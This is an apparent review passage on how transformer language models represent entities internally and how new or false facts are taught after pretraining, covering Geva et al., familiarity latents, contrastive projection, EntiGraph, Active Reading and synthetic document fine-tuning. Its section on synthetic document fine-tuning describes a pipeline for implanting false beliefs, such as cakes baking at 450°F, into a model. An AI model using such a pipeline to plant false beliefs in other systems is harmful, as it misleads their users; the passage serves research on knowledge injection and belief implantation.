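# How language models represent entities they learned only through fine-tuning or synthetic documents

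## What does a model compute when it reads a name?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from what came before it. Most of what it can state about people, films or companies comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training on a very large body of text. Developers can add facts afterwards by training the model further on a small, chosen dataset (fine-tuning) or on synthetic documents, which another model wrote for the purpose. An entity is the person, place, work or thing that a fact is about, and a taught entity is one the model first learned about after pretraining. It is an open question whether a model represents taught entities internally in the same way as entities from pretraining, or in a more limited way that still lets it answer certain questions correctly. Answering it requires knowing how models represent entities from pretraining and how they represent names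 they have no facts about.

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the name Pietro Mennea, for example, can become the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers from a lookup table (the token's embedding), and then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two terms to it:

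$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention block, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For every token, each head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mix of the information in their vectors. The MLP block processes each token's vector separately, passing it through a wide row of artificial neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A fact about a name therefore has to get from the name's tokens to the final position, and only attention can carry it there.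 Because information flows only forwards, the last token of a name is the earliest position where the whole name can be present. Most research on entities examines the model at that position.

### From a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how models recall simple facts. They gave two older open models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion), prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct next token is "Apple". The prompt contains an entity (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by), and the model must supply an attribute (Apple). The prompts came from CounterFact, a public collection of factual statements. The team kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, about 1,200 per model, so their account covers only successful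 recall.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tests when information reaches the final position of the prompt by blocking attention over a run of adjacent layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J). Blocking the final position's attention to the name's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words of the prompt, which carry the relation, lowered that probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the relation reaches the final position before the information about the entity does. A finer test on GPT-2 blocked every token of the name except one. The prediction usually survived if the remaining token was the last one of the name, and typically lost 50 to 100% of its probability otherwise.

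Geva and colleagues read the vector at the name's last token with the logit lens. This method applies the model's output step to an intermediate vector, as if the model had to predict the next word at that point, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's list after layer 25 is mostly noise (Jr, Sr, era, Architects). After layer 35 it contains Hockey, NHL, Rangers and Canucks, and after layer 40 NHL comes first.

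They put a number on this with a measure called the attributes rate. For an entity $s$ they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs by keyword search, kept those that contain the name exactly as written, split them into tokens, and threw out duplicates, common words and tokens shorter than three characters. That leaves a candidate set $A_s$ with, on average, about 1,150 tokens for GPT-2's entities. If $T$ is the list of the 50 tokens that score highest at some position and layer, then

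$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

For Iron Man in GPT-2 after layer 40, a sample of the high-scoring tokens is 3, 2, Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, comics, suit, armor, Tony, Mark, Stark, 2020. The digits 3 and 2 don't count as hits, even though two of the films are called *Iron Man 2* and *Iron Man 3*, because the candidate set has no tokens that short. If the Wikipedia paragraphs contain the other ten, this sample scores 10 out of 12, or 83%. The real measure uses all 50 high-scoring tokens, so 25 hits would give 50%. The measure is crude, since 2020 counts if any paragraph on Iron Man mentions that year, and a true association is missed if Wikipedia words it differently. But it is automatic and treats every layer alike.

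At the last token of the name, the attributes rate climbs through the layers to nearly 50% in both GPT-2 and GPT-J. In the intermediate and upper layers, it is far higher there than at the name's first token, the token after the name or the final position. The average of a name's token embeddings scores only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers must add the rest. To find which part of the layers does this, the team set the output of ten consecutive blocks to zero at the last name token. Removing early MLP blocks cut GPT-2's attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention blocks cut it by less than 30%. This build-up of facts at the end of a name, mostly through early MLP blocks, is called subject enrichment.

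An enriched vector encodes many attributes of the entity, and attribute extraction is the step that retrieves the one needed to complete the prompt. Geva and colleagues decoded each attention block's output at the final position and checked whether the top token matched the model's answer. It did in at least one layer for 68.2% of queries in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for the MLP blocks. Blocking attention to the name in GPT-2 lowered the attention share from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the words outside the name had about the same effect.

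Attention selects one fact from the many in the name's vector, using the relation at the final position as the query. At the moment of extraction, the answer ranks about 1,000th on average among the tokens decoded from the name's vector but first in what attention writes, so attention is not just copying the vector's top token. Extraction also depends on the enrichment, because the extraction rate dropped by up to half when the team fed the attention blocks the name's vectors from early layers.

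Attention heads also store some facts in their own weights. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events (39.3% in GPT-J), the weights of some head are enough by themselves to link a token of the name to the answer. One GPT-2 head links "iPod" to "Apple". Another links the particle "van", as in the name of the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch, to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". The second case matters to anyone who invents names for an experiment, because a model can get a birthplace right from the look of a name, without any facts about the person.

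Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers, and that blocking attention in some layers does not remove information that already moved between positions in earlier ones. The larger limit is that they studied only two models of one type. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated this kind of analysis across architectures and confirmed that early MLP blocks matter most in GPT-type models. In models of the Qwen type, an open family from Alibaba, recall depended more on attention blocks than on MLP blocks. If a Qwen model processes a taught entity in a different sequence of steps from GPT-2, the cause may therefore be the model family rather than how the entity was taught. Only a comparison with an entity the same model learned in pretraining can separate these explanations.

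The vector at a name's last token does not always hold the whole name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can write out a name from that vector. The only other input was a vector, trained separately for each layer, that acts as an instruction to write the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names in a news corpus exactly. Phi-2 reached 93% when it could also copy from the original sentence, so for many names part of the information stays with the earlier tokens and attention retrieves it when needed. How often a name occurs in the Pile, a large open training corpus, mattered more for success than how many tokens it has. As a control, they tested random three-token sequences from the same texts, and Phi-2 recovered only 9% of them. So the model treats names as units, and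 does so better for names it has seen often. Morand and colleagues claim that this ability extends to entities unseen in training, but their frequency result suggests it would work less well for them, and a taught entity starts out unseen.

### Familiarity signals

Besides the facts themselves, a model's activations could carry a familiarity signal, which distinguishes names the model has learned facts about from names it hasn't. The best-known evidence for one comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied Google's open Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it is active on a token when its coefficient there is above zero.

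To label entities as known or unknown to the model, the team took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked the model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The team discarded the cases in between. The labels describe the model's answers, and the team acknowledges that an entity can count as known because of lucky guesses.

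Next they looked at the last token of each name. For every latent in every layer, they computed the share of known entities on which it is active and subtracted the share of unknown entities on which it is active. A latent active on 70% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would get a separation score of 0.65. They reversed the subtraction to score latents for unknown names. Because a latent could separate known from unknown films but fail on cities, they took each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and, for each score, chose the latent whose lowest was highest. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of ordinary text. This gave one known-entity latent and one unknown-entity latent per model. Latents that separate well on all four types were mainly in the middle layers. The known-entity latent is active on Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-entity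 latent is active on the misspelt Michael Joordan and the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

Ferrando and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.07 between latent activity and token probability on general web text. This is evidence that the latents don't merely track how predictable a token is, which could otherwise explain why they distinguish famous titles from obscure ones. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown latent was active on 53% of these titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. The known latent was active on 6%, 22% and 13%. The unknown latent was therefore active on more titles than the known latent in all three models, but many titles activated neither latent or activated the known one. So if the unknown latent is inactive on a single taught name, that is little evidence that the model has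 learned the name. A useful test needs many taught names and a rate for untaught names as a comparison.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the team steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. They used 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Steering with the unknown latent made the model decline to answer nearly every time, while steering with the known latent made it refuse slightly less often than normal and make up answers instead. For example, the unsteered model said the player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin, though it has no facts about him. With moderate steering along the unknown direction, it said it had no access to such information. When the team altered the weights so that no part of the model could write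 along the unknown direction, refusals dropped sharply. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the signal seems to exist before chat training, which appears to have attached refusal to it.

The same directions affect recall. Ferrando and colleagues found a sequence in Gemma 2 much like the one in GPT-2, in which early heads gather the name at its last token and later heads extract attributes from it. The later heads attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Steering with the unknown latent lowered their attention to a known name, and steering with the known latent raised it for an unknown one. For taught entities, this suggests that facts at a name are of limited use while the model still represents the name as unknown. Whether further training changes this is a separate empirical question.

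The causal evidence varies across models. The team compared each latent's effect on attention with that of ten random latents. Steering with the known latent had a larger effect than the random ones in all 10 comparisons in both Gemma 2 2B and the 9B model, and in 7 of 10 in Llama. The unknown latent had a larger effect in 9 of 10 comparisons in Gemma 2 2B, 1 of 10 in the 9B model and 10 of 10 in Llama, although the second-ranked unknown latent in the 9B model did much better than the top-ranked one. In Llama, steering with the known latent did not reduce refusals. The refusal experiments also used a steering vector about twice as large as the residual stream, so they show that the direction can control refusal, but not how much it does so in an ordinary run.

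A familiarity signal is also something other than a measure of whether the answers will be right. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, examined four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones (and on cities, writers and musicians in the same numbers). He used no latents. He measured how concentrated the activity of an MLP block is, at the last token of a prompt such as "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, then

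$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The IPR (inverse participation ratio) is 1 when a single neuron carries all the activity and $1/n$ when $n$ neurons share it equally. His second measure was the entropy of the same $p_i$. He scored both by AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen famous name and a randomly chosen invented name in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

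The better of the two familiarity measures scored 0.946 in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and between 0.957 and 0.984 in the others. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, scored at least 0.99 in all four. Familiarity was thus almost perfectly readable even in the smallest model, though a strict judge found errors in its descriptions of all 42 famous athletes. The largest model (11 billion parameters) described 19 of them without error. A more lenient judge accepted 6 descriptions from the smallest model and 33 from the largest.

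The signal did not lead to caution either. Brzezinka's audit found two refusals and one hedge among 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented people. The prompts asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals but did not rule them out. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and for only 7 of the 42 famous ones. A model's answers about a name are therefore a poor guide to whether it registers the name as familiar.

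### What an unseen name looks like

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, offers a direct look at what is missing when a name has nothing behind it. An ordinary logit lens on an intermediate vector mostly returns generic words (not, more, made), because the model would predict such words after almost any text. Tuomi therefore runs two closely matched prompts, subtracts one internal vector from the other at the same position and layer, and only then converts the difference into tokens:

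$$\Delta\text{logits} = (h_c - h_k)\,W_U^{\top}$$

where $h_c$ and $h_k$ are the two vectors and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores. What the prompts share cancels out. The tokens with the highest scores belong to the first prompt and those with the lowest to the second. The method involves no training, but its output depends on the choice of pair.

One of Tuomi's cases uses three mountains in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. Mount Cook and Everest are real, and Tuomi invented the third, Mount Silverhorn. Silverhorn and Mount Cook have the same description, "the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps, rises to", and Everest's replaces New Zealand's Southern Alps with the Himalayas. Tuomi compares each real mountain with Silverhorn at the final word, "to", just before the height. The entropy in the table measures how widely the model spreads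 probability over possible next tokens, so a low value means the model is confident.

| Mountain | Entropy | Height the model gives | Tokens on that mountain's side of the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 1.23 | 29,032 ft | Nepal, Tibet, Himalaya |
| Cook | 2.14 | 3,724 m | volcano, climbers, Peaks |
| Silverhorn (invented) | 2.36 | about 2,800 m | 1100, 1200, 1300 |

The model gives a specific height for both Cook and Silverhorn, with almost the same confidence. Internally, the real mountains activate geographic concepts, while Silverhorn activates only numbers that could follow "rises to". The model can infer from the prompt's wording that a mountain's height comes next, so it gives a typical one.

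Names of people show the same pattern. Contrasting Nikola Tesla with the invented Ludvig von Vogelkirche gives "alternating" and "electric" on Tesla's side and pieces of the invented name (Vog, von) on Vogelkirche's. Because the invented name is seven tokens longer than the real one, which shifts every later position, Tuomi repeated the comparison with Halvard Kessler, an invented name with the same token length as the real ones. The names Tesla, Curie and Newton still produced words from their fields, while Kessler produced his surname and junk.

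All these readings come from the end of the prompt, so they show which facts arrived there but not whether the name's own tokens held anything that attention failed to pick up. This matters for taught entities because their facts could be present at one position and absent at the other.

There is also a general caveat about absence, and Tuomi states it himself. A token appears near the top of the list only if its direction makes up a large enough share of the difference vector. He puts the threshold at

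$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}$$

with $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $d$ the length of the vector. For Phi-2 this comes to 0.89% of the vector's squared length. Anything weaker drowns in chance alignments, so a missing token sets an upper bound on the signal and cannot show that it is zero. Information that the model never expresses as words would also escape the method altogether.

In one of Tuomi's own examples, the token list missed information that the model had. He compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" at the word "dog", where the two prompts should differ in whether the thing is food. In Phi-2 the top token was "fried". In Qwen2.5-1.5B the best food token ranked 60th, and still only 20th after he averaged over several comparison phrases. Yet a linear probe trained to tell food nouns from animal nouns on the Qwen model classed the "dog" of "hot dog" as food with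 probability 1.00, and the "dog" of "cold dog" with probability 0.00. The same could hold for Silverhorn, or for a taught entity whose facts seem to be missing at its name. The particular words in a token list are also weak evidence, because five copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting weights produced almost entirely different top tokens for the same contrast. Tuomi also picked his pairs by hand and reports the most illustrative of several hundred readings. His mountain examples are best read as showing what an empty name can look like. Where labels exist, a probe is the stronger test.

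### What a fair comparison has to match

Suppose a researcher invents a person, teaches a model ten facts about her and finds that her name produces different activations from Marie Curie's. The difference may come from the way the model learned about her or from the name itself. Brzezinka's study measures how much effect the name alone can have.

The invented athletes' names were meant to match the famous ones in length, but they are slightly longer on average. In the tokenizer that the two smaller Bielik models share, famous names average 3.19 tokens and invented ones 3.90. In the tokenizer of the two larger models, the averages are 6.17 and 6.76. A detector that uses only token count separates famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.681 under the first tokenizer and 0.612 under the second. Both detectors are weak, and with 42 names in each group, the interval around the second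 AUROC extends down to about 0.49, so there may be no true effect under that tokenizer. Still, token count alone could explain an AUROC of 0.65 for an internal familiarity signal on these names. The two tokenizers also split the same names differently, so names matched in length for one model can be mismatched for another.

Careful selection can remove the problem. Token count separated the groups no better than chance among Brzezinka's writers and musicians. It still reached 0.637 among cities under the smaller models' tokenizer, because the names of a few major cities are single tokens and no invented place name is that short.

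Plausibility is harder to match because it has no simple count. The obscure athletes and the invented ones should be equally unfamiliar to the models, so a measure of familiarity alone should not separate them. Brzezinka's concentration measures separated them at 0.699 to 0.824. Length cannot explain this in the smaller models, where token count was at chance for this pair of groups. The separation could come partly from faint knowledge of the real people and partly from odd letter patterns in the made-up names. He treats the figures as an upper limit on what the strings themselves contribute.

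The comparison between famous and obscure real athletes involves no invented names. The separation was 0.971 to 1.000, and token count was close to chance (0.518) in the two larger models. Most of the signal is therefore familiarity, but spelling may contribute enough to obscure a small effect. The natural baseline for a taught invented name is another invented name, made by the same recipe and never taught. The taught facts need the same care, because if the person has a surname beginning with "van" and the birthplace is Amsterdam, a correct answer may come more from an attention head that links "van" to the Netherlands than from the training.

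How well a familiarity probe transfers between kinds of entity depends on both the topic and the wording of the prompt. Brzezinka's original prompts asked "who is" about people and "what is" about cities, and a probe trained on cities fell to 0.637 on athletes in the 7-billion-parameter model. When he used the same neutral question for cities and writers, a probe trained on writers scored 0.999 to 1.000 on cities in all four models, so wording explains why probes trained on people had done worse on cities. Wording doesn't fully explain the losses in the other direction, because even with identical wording, probes trained on cities reached only 0.825 on writers in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.816 in the largest. A probe fitted on one kind of entity may therefore score a taught entity of another kind too low.

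The attributes rate has a similar weakness. If a prompt says "hockey" before an invented player's name, hockey words may rank higher at that name regardless of what the model has learned about him. A test of what a model has learned about an invented hockey player would use the same sentence and relation with three names: his, the name of a real player the model has facts about, and an invented name that the model was not taught and that has as many tokens as his.

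## How are new entities taught to a model after pretraining?

To compare a taught invented name with an untaught one, somebody first has to teach the model an invented name. The usual ways of doing this keep the objective of pretraining. The model reads a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and training adjusts its weights to lower the loss

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

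Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and $w_i$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for tokens the developer masks. The procedures differ in the texts they use and in which tokens they mask.

In question-answer fine-tuning, each training example is a short exchange. For instance, a user asks how many authors the invented writer Nadeem Faraz has cited as influences, and the assistant answers ten. Developers usually exclude the question from the loss, so the model sees the name but is trained to predict only the answer. In continued pretraining, the text is a plain document and the loss includes every token, so the model is also trained to predict the name.

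Either procedure can change all of the model's weights or use LoRA, which keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction, $W' = W + BA$. The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 32 hold only 262,144 in total.

### Why a few documents are not enough

The obvious way to teach a model new facts is to train it on documents that contain them. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose training data ended in November 2023. They fine-tuned three copies of the model for 40 epochs on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events of 2024, then asked questions such as what heat index was recorded in Iba, in the Philippines, on 28 April 2024. The models answered 11% of the questions correctly.

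Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, had no more success with a larger collection of 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly before training on the texts and 38.2% afterwards. The researchers suspect that heavy training on such a narrow corpus damaged the model's general command of English, and that the corpus expresses each fact in too few ways. In pretraining data, by contrast, a common fact may appear in hundreds or thousands of different forms.

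EntiGraph supplies the missing variety by using a second language model (GPT-4 Turbo) to write new texts about each document. The model first lists the document's notable entities, including people, places and concepts. It then writes a short text about each entity's role in the document, and finally a text about how the entities in each pair and triplet relate to one another. The last step produces most of the text. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triplets, so it can yield 1,350 texts, including the 20 about single entities. For "Defining Decay Down", an article by David Plotz about dentistry, EntiGraph wrote separate discussions of enamel and of enamel together with fluoride.

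EntiGraph turned the 1.3 million tokens into 600 million. After two epochs on these, with ordinary web text in about one batch in ten to limit forgetting, Llama 3 8B answered 56.4% of the questions correctly. Its improvement was about 80% of what it gains from having the source texts available while answering. Training on paraphrases of the documents in four styles produced only 43.1%. The paraphrased corpus was far smaller, at 1.8 million tokens, but doubling it from 0.9 million had made almost no difference, so more paraphrases of the same kind would probably not have matched EntiGraph's score.

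In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to rewrite each document. The model first proposes ways to study it, such as putting the events of a historical period on a timeline or linking a new fact about a person to older ones. It then applies each strategy separately to generate the training text. In one version, the prompt also describes the upcoming test, and the model generates likely questions before choosing its strategies.

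Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7% for recall on SimpleQA, a public set of short and deliberately difficult factual questions. Fine-tuning on the raw documents raised its score to 16%. Paraphrases raised it to 26%, machine-written question-answer pairs to 48%, and Active Reading to 63%, or 66% when the test was described in advance. Each method that generated text produced about 4 billion words.

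The 66% equals what the 8B model scored without this training when it had the right documents in its prompt. A larger chat model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, reached 91% with the documents in its prompt. The conditions were also favourable, because the test used only the 3,449 questions that Wikipedia can answer and the model trained only on the matching articles. When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles, accuracy fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text.

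### Synthetic document fine-tuning

EntiGraph and Active Reading start from existing documents and are meant to stay faithful to them. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) starts from a claim, usually a false one, and generates documents that might exist if it were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline. One of the false claims it uses is that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F).

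1. The researchers represent the claim as a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it holds, with background, supporting reasoning and consequences. This settles questions that the bare claim leaves open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, the documents would need to agree on whether the year still has the same length.
2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then thinks of specific documents within each type.
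3. It writes the documents, criticises each one and revises it.
4. The researchers put the same marker tag at the start of every document and mask it in the loss. They add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They train a chat model on the mixture as if it were pretraining text, using LoRA.

The tag and the web pages in step 4 are meant to stop the model from bringing up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions, as it did without them. Step 5 is unusual because the model is trained on plain documents again after its chat training, whereas Yang and colleagues continued pretraining a base model and then trained it to follow instructions.

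Slocum and colleagues implanted one claim at a time, in most experiments into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages per claim. Other teams use fewer documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models with standard synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), each for one epoch on 10,000 documents about a single fact. It also tested a variant that needs only 200 to 500 documents per fact, in which a masked prompt states the fact before each document. The variant worked better than prompting an untrained model, but when a conversation partner argued against the resulting beliefs, they gave way more easily than those from standard SDF. The variant is also less relevant to taught entities, because the model can read the fact in the prompt instead of recalling it from its weights.

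Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) with fine-tuning on paraphrases of the universe context. They identified the diversity of the documents as a main reason why claims taught through SDF carry over to new tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. This carryover does not by itself show that the model internally represents the claims as true.

### Which facts, formats and tests work

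Zhao and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment to find out why fine-tuning had failed on the 2024 articles. On an easier task, where the same model learned to write in a given tone, an independent model matched its replies to the right one of ten tones 96% of the time. The articles, by contrast, contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, and the model was trained on them in article form but had to answer questions. The team varied each of these factors separately.

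| What varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 |
| Type of fact | Numerical, categorical or emotional |
| Subject | Real entity, fictional entity, or a persona for the model to adopt |
| Training format | Question-answer pairs, multi-turn conversations, role-play answers, Wikipedia-style articles, reasoning problems |
| Test | Direct question, conversational question, role-play question, filling a blank in an article, finishing a cut-off article, reasoning problem |

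The researchers trained nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on 350 datasets. They ran all six tests on each model, for roughly 4,000 results. Every dataset had about 10,000 characters of text per fact, so a set of 20 facts filled roughly 777 question-answer pairs or 100 articles. They kept only test questions that a model could answer with the facts in its prompt, so a wrong answer should reflect poor recall rather than a bad question.

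The real entities came from short Wikipedia entries in ten categories, including sportspeople, companies, plants and animals. Each had a fictional counterpart with a similar biography. For example, Gottfried Dienst became Gotthard Dietrich, also a Swiss referee but with different dates and matches. The facts to be taught were invented for both real and fictional entities, in pairs that cannot both be true. Dietrich gave out either 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career, and the dataset included one of the two at random, so a model has no basis for preferring the correct version unless training has taught it.

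With 20 facts, accuracy was highest when models were trained on question-answer pairs and tested with direct questions. Question-answer training was also at or near the top on every other test except reasoning. Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst training formats, particularly for direct questions. Models trained on question-answer pairs were even better at completing articles than models trained on articles, so a mismatch between training format and test cannot fully explain the articles' poor results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retrieving a fact from the middle of a long document when asked for it directly, but they did not test this.

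Reasoning problems were difficult in every format. A typical problem is to estimate how many members of parliament a diplomat in Australia could realistically meet in one term. A taught fact about another diplomat would help. Training on similar problems gave the best results on this test, but they were still low, and it made the models worse at answering direct questions.

Numbers were harder to teach than categorical facts, especially through articles. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but the number wrong, for example answering that a campaign had 912 donors instead of 578. Emotional facts, such as a baker's satisfaction when her dough rises, were at least as easy to teach as categorical ones. Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data and the number of epochs grew too. The largest runs used only Gemini 1.5 Pro and one random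 seed each, so their exact figures are less reliable. The team compared the two models with 20 facts and found the same patterns.

Fictional entities were not noticeably harder to teach than real ones. In the 20-fact runs, accuracy depended much more on the training format than on whether the entity existed. The real entities were mostly obscure, because the study used short Wikipedia entries to avoid inventing facts that might contradict what the model already knew about well-known entities. The facts were new in both groups. The study did not test whether it is easier to teach a model a new fact about Marie Curie than about an invented chemist. It also measured only answers, not internal representations.

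The advantage of question-answer pairs may also be limited to small datasets. Zhao and colleagues restrict their conclusions to fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and expect continued pretraining to behave differently. Lin and colleagues found that question-answer pairs beat paraphrases, but their benefit levelled off as the amount of text grew, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words.

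### How researchers check that an entity is new

Inventing a name is the simplest way to ensure that the model has no facts about the entity. The model can still guess some answers from a name's spelling or a question's wording, so researchers also test what it can answer before the training.

Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 their questions with and without the source text. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the text and 51.3% without it, and they concluded that the collection was obscure enough for their study. But random choice among four options would score only 25%, so either the collection wasn't entirely new to GPT-4 or some questions were easy to guess. The effect of the training should be measured from Llama 3 8B's base score of 39.5%.

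Recent events are another option because they are absent from the pretraining data, but a model can still favor a false claim about them. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events from after the model's training cutoff and implanted the claim that they had not happened. Even before the claim was implanted, the model often agreed with it, because the events were unlikely given its pretraining data.

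In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tried to build a corpus of new facts. GPT-4o wrote 100 short premises about invented events and expanded each into a sheet of people, places and dates. From each sheet it wrote 15 documents, such as news articles, blog posts and company manuals, and then five questions about each document. To check whether the facts were new, the team had GPT-4o try to answer all 7,500 questions without the documents. They discarded the questions it got right, along with exact duplicates, which left 3,036.

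Kirchenbauer and colleagues document problems that remained in the dataset. Some different questions share an answer. For example, the first pilot test of one invented protocol and the first sound-absorbing moat both took place at "Lake Ypsilon". For the multiple-choice version, a small model selected the wrong options from the answers to other questions. As a result, "Western and Eastern" is an option in almost a third of the questions, including one about who discovered a phenomenon. Other questions have two defensible answers, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity".

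The most serious problem appeared when a third of the events were held out of training. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 31.9% to 45.3% on questions about events in the training data, and from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about the held-out events. The two gains differ by about half a percentage point, so almost all of the improvement could come from learning what GPT-4o's invented stories tend to look like. Reporting only the first gain would have made it look like new knowledge. Overlap in words and names between the two sets did not explain the result.

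The team trained on mixtures that were only 5% fiction, because with 50% or more the models memorised documents word for word and showed no sign of generalising. Of the texts they tried, including full documents, fact sheets improved the models' answers to the questions least, even though the models learned the sheets' text almost perfectly. Because there were few sheets, the models trained on each one far more often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the list format.

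### Invented names, obscure names and famous names

Studies of knowledge injection often don't distinguish between teaching a model about an invented name, a real name that was rare in its pretraining data, and a famous name it already associates with many facts. These cases differ in what the model associates with the name before the new training starts.

| What the researchers teach | What the model already has | Where it has mostly been tested |
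|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented name | Only hints from spelling and context | Question-answer and article fine-tuning (Zhao and colleagues), training on fictional documents (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) |
| Facts about a real but obscure name | Possibly a faint trace from pretraining | EntiGraph, Active Reading, and the real entities of Zhao and colleagues |
| A new claim about a famous name or subject | A detailed representation, often with facts that contradict the claim | SDF (Slocum and colleagues) |

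Active Reading is the clearest example of training on obscure names. Lin and colleagues state that the Wikipedia facts appeared several times in the pretraining data of every mainstream model, so the training may have made weakly stored facts easier to retrieve instead of adding new ones. For EntiGraph, the article is usually the obscure part. Llama 3 8B certainly had facts about enamel before it was trained on "Defining Decay Down", and the questions always include the article's title and author to make clear which text they are about.

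Researchers have mostly used SDF to teach models new claims about subjects they already know well. Slocum and colleagues sort their claims by how hard they should be to implant. The easiest are false claims about events after the end of the training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. False but conceivable claims about earlier events should be harder, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Harder still are technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air, and claims that contradict basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. The names in all of these claims are real, and the model can connect each claim to what it already represents about Indonesia, Johnson or gravity.

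SDF's success on such claims is therefore weak evidence that it could build a representation of a person nobody has heard of. Researchers could use the same pipeline to teach a model about an invented person, since a universe context can describe one as easily as an invented baking temperature, but they would need to test the result separately. Invented names are the strictest test of whether teaching creates an entity, because the model has no facts already stored under the name.

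## Are fine-tuned facts retrieved at the entity's name or at the end of the prompt?

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with" and correctly continues with the name of a co-star it learned about only in fine-tuning. It may have added the new fact to the vectors at "Keanu Reeves", as it does with many facts from pretraining, and then moved it to the end of the prompt. Or it may have retrieved the co-star only at the last word, "with", leaving the vectors at the name mostly unchanged and without the new fact.

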